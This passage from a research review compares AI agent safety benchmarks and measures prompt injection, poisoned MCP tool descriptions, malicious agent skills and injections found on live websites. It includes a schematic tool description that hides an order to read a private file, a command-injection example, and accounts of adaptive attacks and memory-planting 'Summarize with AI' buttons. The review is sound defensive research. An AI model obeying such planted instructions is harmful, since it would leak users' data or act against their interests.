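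The 18 models also provide fewer than 18 independent observations, because models from the same developer share data and training methods. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is +0.02 with all the models included, but it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

Two tests may also be related even if a small study finds no significant correlation between them. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. The agreement between planted and natural flaws might well be weaker than that for agents, as it was for fuzzers, and a study of this size would then often miss it.

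### Scores that reward a constant answer

The scoring formula can also make a ranking misleading. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" earns a higher F1 score than five real models, even though all five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), or 0.690. The F1 of o3-mini is only slightly higher, at 0.702. It correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but, judging by its balanced accuracy, caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy separates the two more clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for the constant answer.

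Specificity has the opposite flaw, because a model that calls everything safe gets a perfect score. The choice of measure also changes the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku ranks last of the 18 models on balanced accuracy and fifteenth on specificity, while GPT-4.1 nano ranks fifteenth on balanced accuracy and sixth on specificity.

On benchmarks where the model acts, doing nothing is the equivalent of giving a constant answer. An agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues tested whether indiscriminate refusal explains the AgentHarm ranking by giving the models harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked second on AgentHarm, refused 60% of them, but across 17 models, refusing harmless prompts did not correlate with doing well on AgentHarm.

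AgentHarm's main score counts only what the agent achieved, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails scores as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, which came first of the 18 models, is one of the least capable of them. Its score may reflect good refusals, poor tool use or both.

InjecAgent's treatment of invalid answers raises the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 cases, so its score depends on how the tester handles the other 184.

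| Share of attacks resisted | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers only | 32% | 71% |
| Invalid answers count as successful attacks | 12% | 70% |
| Invalid answers count as safe | 74% | 71% |

Under the last rule, a model that produces gibberish more than half the time moves ahead of one that almost always works. More capable models tended to give more valid answers (ρ = 0.55), so the rule for invalid answers favours either strong or weak models as a group.

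Some agents are safe only because they do little, and a benchmark can identify them by also scoring useful work. AgentDojo does this, but Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks in their catalogue measure only safety. Companies deploy agents that can do the job, so attacks that fail against a weak model provide little evidence of what a stronger model from the same developer would do in real use.

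### General capability as a third quantity

General capability could link two safety tests in the way that suite size linked mutation scores to the detection of real faults. If two safety tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with capability and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. The standard correction for two tests x and y and a third quantity z is

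r(xy, adjusted) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)),

which gives 0 in this example. Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks. They took the average of two question-and-answer exams, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), as their measure of capability. They removed the part of each model's rank that this average could predict, then correlated what was left.

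Capability affects benchmark scores in different ways. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU score, while specificity had a correlation of only 0.16. On AgentDojo in 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. A later model such as GPT-5.4 can resist every standard attack, so the relation between capability and safety can change from one generation of models to the next.

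After the adjustment, none of the three benchmarks had a detectable correlation with success on a set of ordinary retail tasks. The largest correlation, positive or negative, was 0.23 in size, whereas capability alone had a correlation of 0.60. AgentHarm did predict results well on one outside test, a jailbreak test that wraps forbidden requests in wording designed to get round a model's refusals. Models that did less harm on AgentHarm also gave less help with these requests, with an adjusted correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Capability is very unlikely to explain this, because its correlation with the jailbreak results was only 0.08.

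This is the study's clearest case of one planted test predicting another, but both tests measure nearly the same thing, compliance with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the interval includes zero if both would have scored as very safe. AgentHarm showed no clear link with blackmail and leaking in the fictional scenarios (0.13), and neither R-Judge nor InjecAgent clearly predicted the jailbreak results. Scores in this study predicted the same kind of failure in a new format, but there is little sign that they predicted other kinds of failure.

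### The same attack in two places

Even within one kind of failure, a small change in the test can reorder the models. Sakib and colleagues put the same injected text either in a tool's output, as AgentDojo normally does, or in the tool's description, which an agent reads before choosing a tool. They kept the models, user tasks, attacker's goals and scoring the same. Among 13 models, 35 of the 78 pairs changed order between the two placements, so τ = (43 − 35)/78 = 0.10.

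Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the injections in tool outputs and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% and 6.8%. Which model is safer depends on the mix of attacks. If a share q of attacks arrives through tool descriptions, Gemini's overall rate is 8.8(1 − q) + 74.6q and GPT-4.1's is 54.9(1 − q) + 6.8q. The two rates are equal at q = 0.40, and GPT-4.1 is safer above that. A company relying on AgentDojo's usual test, where q = 0, would choose Gemini regardless of the attacks it actually faced.

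These preferences are fairly stable for a given model. When Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's settings to predict which location would be more dangerous for a model in the fourth, they were right 77% of the time. Testing both locations can therefore help predict which will be more dangerous for that model on new tasks. However, the experiment used essentially one style of attack, and in a statistical breakdown the content of the attack mattered even more than its location.

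Rankings of defences have the same weakness. On three models in the banking setting, repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 51.1% of the time without this defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld tools the task didn't seem to need stopped both kinds of attack completely, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

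## Malicious tool servers and honest servers with flaws

A tool server can endanger an agent in two ways. It may be built to do harm, like a server with the poisoned tool descriptions that Sakib and colleagues tested, or it may be honest but have a mistake in its code that someone else can exploit. Agent benchmarks mostly plant malicious tools, whereas the vulnerability reports that researchers have collected from real servers describe unintentional mistakes.

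A malicious server may hide its orders in a tool's description:

```
tool: daily_quote
description: "Returns a quotation for the day.
              [order to the agent: before any task with files,
               read a private file; a made-up security reason]"
```

The agent reads the description in advance, so the order can take effect even if the user never asks for a quotation. Other malicious servers have innocent descriptions and hide the attack in their code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a map server that replaces the official map service's address with an attacker's. The server assembles the new address from character codes, so a text search of the program would not find it.

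A flawed server's description is truthful:

```
tool: page_to_text
description: "Converts a web page to text."

function page_to_text(address):
    run_command("convert " + address)   # nothing checks the address
```

If the address contains characters that the command line treats as the start of another command, the computer runs that command too. The dangerous text might come from a hostile user or from a page the agent has read. Researchers call these flaws "taint-style", meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation.

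Malicious tool servers and honest servers with flaws require different abilities from a model. The model has to ignore official-looking instructions in a malicious server's tool description. When an honest server has a flaw, the model has to recognize that an argument it is about to pass on is dangerous, even though the tool's description contains no warning.

### Real servers with planted attacks

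Two benchmarks of malicious tools have "real-world MCP servers" in their full titles. The servers are real, but the researchers planted the attacks.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 353 tools from 45 public servers. Language models wrote its 1,348 test cases, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's list of genuine tools and gives the agent a harmless request. An attack succeeds if the agent misuses one of the genuine tools, for example by sending the user's email to an attacker's address. If the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, the attack counts as a failure because it is not stealthy. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures.

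The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Phi-4 (70.2%). Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off was the least vulnerable at 5.1%. Turning reasoning on raised the rates of the four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 percentage points. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on longer tasks, with up to 20 steps and several servers. Each of the 245 tasks contains one planted attack. About 75% of the attacks come from the server, 13% from the user and 12% from the host, the application that runs the agent. Attack success rates for the 13 models ranged from 29.8% (Qwen3-235B) to 48.2% (o4-mini). With 245 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of roughly six points, so many models with similar rates can't be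 reliably ranked against each other.

The overall rates also depend on the mix of attacks. Host-side attacks succeeded 82% of the time on average, so they account for about a quarter of successful attacks even though they make up an eighth of the tasks. One type of host-side attack, which forges identity information, succeeded every time against every model and so had no effect on the ranking.

Three models appear in both benchmarks.

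| Model | MCPTox | MCP-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.6% with reasoning, 17.2% without | 29.8% |

Gemini is the most vulnerable of the three models on both benchmarks. Whether the other two rank in the same order on both depends on Qwen's reasoning mode in MCPTox, so Kendall's τ is either 0.33 or 1. Three models are too few to show that the benchmarks agree, and because both use planted attacks, agreement would not by itself show that they predict real-world risk.

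Model rankings can also differ within a benchmark. In MCP-SafetyBench, financial analysis had the highest average attack success rate of the five domains and web search the lowest. Of the 78 pairs of models, 38 are in the same order in both domains, 35 are in opposite orders and five tie, which gives a τ of 0.04. With 53 tasks in each domain, noise accounts for some of this disagreement, but a few of the differences are large. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 51% of the time in financial analysis and 13% in web search, while the rates for Grok 4 were 40% and 43%.

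The wording of an attack also affects how often it succeeds. When Wang, Gao and colleagues put a tag reading "IMPORTANT" in front of the hidden instructions, the success rate of attacks that alter a tool's arguments fell from 47.7% to 6.4% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but rose slightly, from 34.6% to 36.8%, against Llama 3.1 70B. Adding the tag therefore changed Claude from the more vulnerable of the two models to much the safer one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of the level of risk for current agents.

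### Sixteen tools

Tests of defences against malicious servers often use very few tools. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) present a system that decides whether to admit a tool before an agent can use it. They tested it on eight benign tools and eight malicious versions of real open-source tools. Using evidence from descriptions, system calls and trial runs, it rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the benign ones. The reported 88% accuracy therefore represents 14 correct decisions out of 16. Rejecting six of eight malicious tools is consistent with a true detection rate from about 35% to 97%.

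When the researchers added an analysis of the source code, the ranking of their three decision methods depended on two or three tools. A method based on risk scores caught all eight malicious tools but rejected five of the eight benign ones. Formal rules and a language model each caught seven malicious tools and rejected two benign ones. One of the benign tools they rejected was an administrative program that can run code and capture the screen. Such a program is dangerous if misused, but it isn't malicious. Eight benign tools are too few to show how often dangerous tools would be mistaken for malicious ones among thousands.

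### Disclosed flaws in honest servers

The best evidence about honest mistakes comes from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They searched a US government database of vulnerabilities and the issue pages of 100 popular servers, and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

| Type of vulnerability | Number |
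|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal | 9 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding (tricking a browser into reaching a local server) | 4 |
| Making the server send requests to internal addresses | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL (database) injection | 2 |

Of the 53 cases, 43 (81%) are taint-style, meaning they involve unchecked input. The other ten are unauthorised access and DNS rebinding. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with command injection, path traversal and remote code execution making up most of its entries. The two studies' totals differ, though, because even a count of published flaws depends on the judgement of whoever sorts them. Both used records up to February 2026, but one accepted 35 of 116 database entries as flaws in open-source servers, while the other accepted 24 of 119 even though it also covered clients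 and development kits.

One real case, a server called Markdownify, resembles the schematic example. It converts web pages to a simple text format, and its code originally checked only that the user had supplied an address, so an attacker could make it fetch private pages from inside its own network. The developers added a filter, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs and found that four left the flaw exploitable. A repair took 37 days on average.

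The team also tested these flaws with 792 hostile prompts. The flaws occurred naturally, and only the attempts to exploit them were planted. GPT-4o carried out the exploit in 56.6% of attempts. Adding a warning about the risk to each tool's description reduced this to 6.7%, and also asking the model to reconsider each call reduced it to 0.04%. Without the request to reconsider, a warning about the wrong type of flaw reduced the rate to 9.9%, while a general warning reduced it to 21.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more cautious in using the tool, not from identifying the right flaw.

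### How common each kind is

Disclosed vulnerabilities show what goes wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many servers researchers have examined closely. Surveys of whole registries have a known total, so they can be used to calculate rates. They cover servers and agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Skills can be malicious or flawed in much the same ways as servers.

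*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study by Hasan and colleagues of 1,899 open-source server projects, which found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes that study's method as a mixed form of static analysis. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) studied 67,057 servers in six registries and found 833 vulnerable ones and 18 with suspicious descriptions. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent test requests to 414 servers running on the internet and found 68 vulnerabilities. Since one server can have several vulnerabilities, these affect at most 68 servers, or 16%.

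More surveys cover skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills with static analysis and a language model. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers had confirmed. *MalSkills* (2026) and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) used automatic scans followed by manual review. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separated skills whose purpose is hidden from those whose purpose is openly stated. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge each skill's intent and the damage it could do.

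| Survey | Examined | Flawed or risky | Malicious or suspected | Basis for the malicious count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | 7.2% | 5.5% | Static analysis |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers | 1.2% | 0.03% | Scan of descriptions |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | About 25% | About 5% | Static analysis and a language model |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | 49.0% | 5.4% | Language model's verdict |
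| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 skills | – | 1.9% | Scan, then manual review |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills | – | 0.27% | Scan, then manual review |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | – | 0.16% | Suspicious skills run in isolation |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills | – | 0.06% | Confirmed and hidden only |

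(The percentages for Li and Gao assume that their scanner covered every server in the study.)

The reported malicious shares differ by a factor of more than 100, and much of the difference among the skill surveys corresponds to how they identified malicious skills. Surveys that used automatic verdicts report figures near 5%, while the large surveys that confirmed each case report figures below 0.3%. According to Pandey and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* started with 4,287 suspicious skills and confirmed 157 of them, or 3.7%. Automatic verdicts can also include skills that don't threaten the people who install them. In Pandey and colleagues' own survey, about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published as tools for offensive security work.

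Confirmed counts tend to be too low, because a trial run exercises only part of a skill's code. In Pandey and colleagues' survey, half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the trial. Marketplaces also delete malicious skills they discover. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills whose code was no longer available, and warns that this could make its figures too low.

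The "flawed or risky" column also mixes different things. The 49% in Pandey and colleagues' survey measures exposure, such as a skill having access to both private data and the internet, which is not a proven mistake. Their results show that marketplaces can rank differently on exposure and malice. ClawHub had a larger share of risky skills than skillsmp (65.6% against 39.0%) but a smaller share with signs of malice (3.6% against 6.6%). The malice comparison is fragile because ClawHub's figure was 6.3% before the researchers enlarged their sample.

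### What the shares do to a ranking

These shares can serve as weights in the same average that reversed the ranking of two agents facing attacks and ordinary hazards. Suppose agent P does harm in 10% of its encounters with malicious servers and 30% of those with flawed ones, while agent Q does harm in 40% and 20%. If a share q of the troublesome servers is malicious, P does harm in (30 − 20q)% of encounters and Q in (20 + 20q)%. The two rates are equal at q = 0.25.

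| Source of the mix | Malicious share of troublesome items | Agent P fails | Agent Q fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark of malicious servers | 100% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 43% | 21.3% | 28.7% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 17% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Li and Gao | 2% | 29.6% | 20.4% |

(The middle column assumes that no item is both malicious and flawed.)

A benchmark like MCPTox would put P far ahead of Q. P also leads under the first survey's mix, though by much less, and Q leads under the other two. The choice between these agents therefore depends on which survey is right about the mix, and the surveys' estimates differ by a factor of 20.

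This calculation also treats every encounter with a flawed server as dangerous, which exaggerates the flaws. A malicious server can attack whenever an agent connects to it, but a flawed one usually does harm only when hostile input arrives. With Li and Gao's counts, if a fraction a of sessions with flawed servers brings such input, the malicious share of dangerous encounters is

18 / (18 + 833a).

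This exceeds 25% once a falls below about 6.5%, which makes P the safer agent again. At a = 2%, the 18 suspicious servers would cause slightly more dangerous encounters than the 833 flawed ones, if all 18 really are malicious and people use them as often. None of the surveys measures a, so a count of flawed and malicious servers can't establish the flaw mix that an agent faces.

### No ranking on both kinds

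None of the experiments described so far ranks the same models on both malicious and flawed servers. MCPTox and MCP-SafetyBench rank models on planted attacks. Shi and colleagues used naturally occurring flaws, but tested only GPT-4o. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 42.0% of the time in MCP-SafetyBench and 56.6% of the time on the flawed servers. The attacks and tasks differ too much for this gap to tell us much, and results for a single model can't show whether models would rank the same way on both kinds of server.

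Hao and Tan (2026) combine the two kinds of problem in *MCP Pitfall Lab*. They built workflows with typical design mistakes, such as a missing check on who may receive an email, and attacked them with poisoned descriptions, malicious servers and images containing instructions. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs across four models. This overall figure reflects both the attack and the developer's mistake, so it doesn't show how a model would perform with either alone.

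The evidence for defences has the same gap, and there are reasons to expect defences to rank differently against malicious servers than against honest servers with flaws. A scanner that searches descriptions for hidden instructions will find nothing wrong with an honest server that fails to check its input. The warnings that Shi and colleagues add to descriptions are meant for servers that the user can trust. AgentBound, which limits the files and network addresses a server can reach, is meant to contain both buggy and malicious behaviour, but its reported security tests used malicious servers. Even in principle, AgentBound can't stop harm that stays within a server's permissions. For example, a mail server must be allowed to send mail, so it can still send mail to the wrong person, whether an attacker designed it to or an honest programmer forgot to check the recipient.

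### Malicious skills from testers and from attackers

A narrower comparison is possible for programs that detect malicious skills. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published, which count here as naturally occurring because they were not made for a test. They also generated 3,214 with a language model, keeping a skill only if a trial run produced evidence of the intended attack, and took 27 more from the test suites of existing detectors.

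Guo and colleagues compare 12 detector set-ups on the full collection and on the published skills. The full collection includes the published skills, which makes differences between the two harder to see. For five of the set-ups, the table uses the paper's counts to subtract the published skills from the full collection.

| Detector | Planted skills found, of 3,241 | Published skills found, of 703 |
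|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99% | 92–96% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92% | 98% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 89% | 74% |
| Snyk | 18% | 77% |
| VirusTotal | 7% | 88% |

(The range for Sentry comes from its results on the four commonest behaviours, which cover 675 of the 703 skills.)

Six of the ten pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so τ is 0.2. The rankings therefore differ less than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call them almost opposite. They name VirusTotal as one of the two leaders on published skills, but Sentry ranks ahead of it in their own figures. These five detectors include the ones that moved most, so τ could be higher for all 12.

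The mix of flaws explains most of the change in the detectors' ranking. Among the published skills, 87% deliver malware, usually by telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts uploaded 81% of the set. VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus engines, found 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials. If the four most common behaviours counted equally, it would find 33%, behind Sentry (91%), Cisco (88%) and AI-Infra-Guard (78%). The four detectors would then rank in the same order as on the planted skills. Three of the behaviours have only 15 to 33 examples each, so this agreement is tentative.

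Both sets may favour some detectors. Guo and colleagues started from public security reports to find the published skills, and antivirus companies may have used the same reports to add those files to their databases. For the planted set, GPT-5.4-mini helped filter the generated skills. The Cisco and AI-Infra-Guard detectors ran on the same model, so they may do well partly because the filtering kept attacks that the model can detect. The table also leaves out false alarms. Sentry wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 popular benign skills, and VirusTotal flagged four.

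### Planning for the worst case

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) calls malicious servers a primary threat, and there is a good argument for testing against them despite their low confirmed shares. Unlike people who make honest mistakes, attackers choose the method that works best against current defences and can repeat it as often as they like. A kind of attack that is rare this month may become common as soon as it proves profitable.

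The reported share of malicious skills on ClawHub varies widely. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* confirmed 76, about 2% of the registry, though its researchers lacked time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800, roughly 20%. Even at the 0.27% that *MalSkills* found, a user who picked 50 skills at random would have about a one in eight chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

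Guo and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a benchmark limited to today's attacks can't show which detector is better. Only 12 of their 703 published skills try to take over the agent's goals or instructions instead of attacking the computer. Without generated examples, the benchmark would barely test detectors on such takeovers before attackers tried them more often.

The argument supports testing for malicious tools, but a score on a fixed set of attacks is not a worst-case estimate. When Wang, Gao and colleagues moved attacks from InjecAgent into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, only 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for tool descriptions. A tester who used only the first set would have judged the model almost immune. The same limitation applies to MCPTox, which acknowledges that its attacks were not optimised against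 any particular defence.

An attacker who can't persuade a company to install a malicious server can look for a flaw in an honest server the company already uses. Of the 53 disclosed flaws, 27 would let the attacker run commands on the machine. A worst-case test would therefore include both malicious servers and honest servers with flaws, and report a separate failure rate for each.

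## Planted prompt injections and those found in the wild

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo plant prompt injections in the web pages, emails and documents that agents read. In 2026 several groups published searches for injections that other people had put on real websites. The people who wrote these injections wanted to influence AI systems rather than test them, so the injections count here as naturally occurring, as do the malicious skills that attackers published.

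### A fixed template, goal and place

An injection in a benchmark usually combines a template, which is stock wording that makes the instruction look urgent or official; a goal, such as a payment to the attacker's account; and a place in the email or web page where the text appears. AgentDojo has many goals and several places, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its built-in attacks as fixed templates. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, adds that AgentDojo and InjecAgent both use injected text chosen without regard to the model under test.

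A fixed injection template resembles the magic value in a LAVA bug, because a defence can do well on a fixed set of injections by recognising their wording. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), developers generally designed early defences for a fixed set of handwritten injections and also tested them on such a set.

An attacker can keep rewording an injection without changing its goal. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the agent responds and revises the text until it works or the budget runs out. Adaptive tests are harder to run than fixed ones, and a weak attacker can make a defence look strong. *RAISED* tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* warns that such a failure is not evidence of robustness,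 and it claims protection only against fixed injections.

### Eight pages in a million

The most complete count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches and removed more than half, which were tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss injections. That left injections on about eight pages per million.

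Google scanned several editions of the same archive with a similar method and sorted the matches with its Gemini model, then with human reviewers. Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year.

| Source | Material searched | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web pages | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages |
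| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | No total, but malicious injections rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Microsoft | 60 days of links in email | 50 different prompts from 31 companies |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 1.09 million suspicious pages | 58,036 pages with an injection |

The last row works out to 5.3% of pages the agent's filters had already picked out as suspicious, so it is not a rate for the whole web. The rate of eight in a million is a lower bound because the search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages or in disguised wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A site could also show an injection only to AI agents and an ordinary page to the archive's crawler.

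### Mostly nonsense and notices

Khodayari and colleagues added a few thousand injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted all 15,387 by aim. Some injections have more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
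| Override earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common injection is a request for random numbers. The sites' own operators placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl part of the collection, many of them to keep AI crawlers away. Few showed signs of being tailored to a particular target. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the collection, and about a quarter of the injections that Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected were in a different language from the page.

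Fixed templates are therefore a fair imitation of the injections on the web today, unlike LAVA's magic values, which were a poor imitation of real bugs. The goals of planted injections are less realistic. AgentDojo's attackers want payments, personal data or clicks on a phishing link, whereas fewer than one in a thousand of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to steal data.

The mix depends on where researchers look. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that 14.2% of the injections in its own data were meant to destroy data. In the collection of Khodayari and colleagues, only 157 injections (1%) contained destructive commands or anything similar. A security company presumably sees more hostile sites than a general archive contains. But most observers agree that the attacks are crude. Google did not find many that used the data-theft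 techniques researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites pointed to organised tools.

### A scam advert and a summary button

In one of the more elaborate cases, which Unit 42 reported in December 2025, a scam web page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code also contained hidden messages telling any AI system that reviews adverts to approve the page. The scammer made 24 attempts, hiding the same request in different ways so that at least one might get past a filter. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

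Microsoft researchers found that some companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request. The request asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. An assistant that obeyed might favour that company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, law and other fields, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get cited by AI systems.

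Microsoft says it has since added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and that several reported behaviours no longer work. The protections include filters for known injections, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a page where users can inspect and delete what the assistant remembers. Microsoft does not say how many assistants had stored such a request.

Both cases are evidence of attempts rather than harm. Anyone can find an injection on a public page, but only an agent's operator or user can see whether the agent followed it. Searching the web therefore can't provide a success rate, so researchers have to run the injections against models to measure one.

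### The same injections before and after rewriting

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections from their collection, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest (3.9%) when the page had been reduced to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. It was only 0.2% for the full response from the web server, but in about a quarter of those runs the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer. The models had no tools, so an injection could only affect the summary.

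Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested agents with tools and measured what happens when an attacker adapts. They took 1,024 tasks from their benchmark, in which 83% of the injections come from live websites and the rest from an earlier benchmark. Each agent first faced the injection in its original form. If it resisted, one AI model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. A program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

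| Model | Success with the injection as found | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |

The order changes a good deal. Of the 21 pairs of models, 12 keep their order, seven reverse it and two tie on the original injections, so τ = (12 − 7)/21 = 0.24. The original injections succeeded only five to 41 times per model, so some of the reversals could be noise, but the one between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2 probably isn't. The original injections succeeded 21 times against Sonnet and six times against Kimi. If the two were equally vulnerable, a split like that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Yet Kimi was about three times as vulnerable as Sonnet once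 the attacker could adapt.

Sonnet 5 also did worse than GPT-5.5 in a separate test with fixed injections from the same benchmark. On 19.7% of pages, Sonnet 5 followed an injection even though it had correctly labelled it as an attack when asked to classify the page. GPT-5.5 did this on 2.0% of pages. Sonnet's figure is much higher than the 2.1% in the table, probably because the two tests define success differently. In the separate test, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the injection at all, while the table counts only runs in which the agent completed the attacker's whole goal.

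Part of the rise from one column to the next could come from the number of attempts instead of the rewriting. If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance p of success, 64 attempts would succeed on a share

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

of the tasks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with p = 4.0%, that is 93%, almost exactly the measured rate. For Kimi K2 it is 31%, far below the measured 95%. Tasks differ in difficulty, so repeating the same text would really achieve less than this formula suggests. Rewriting must therefore explain most of Kimi's rise, but the data can't separate the two effects for Flash-Lite. A run with 64 unchanged repeats would.

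The success rate of attacks also varies with the attacker's goal. Adaptive attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.6% of the time when the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but 7.9% of the time when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%.

### People as adaptive attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

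*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the later Gray Swan contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

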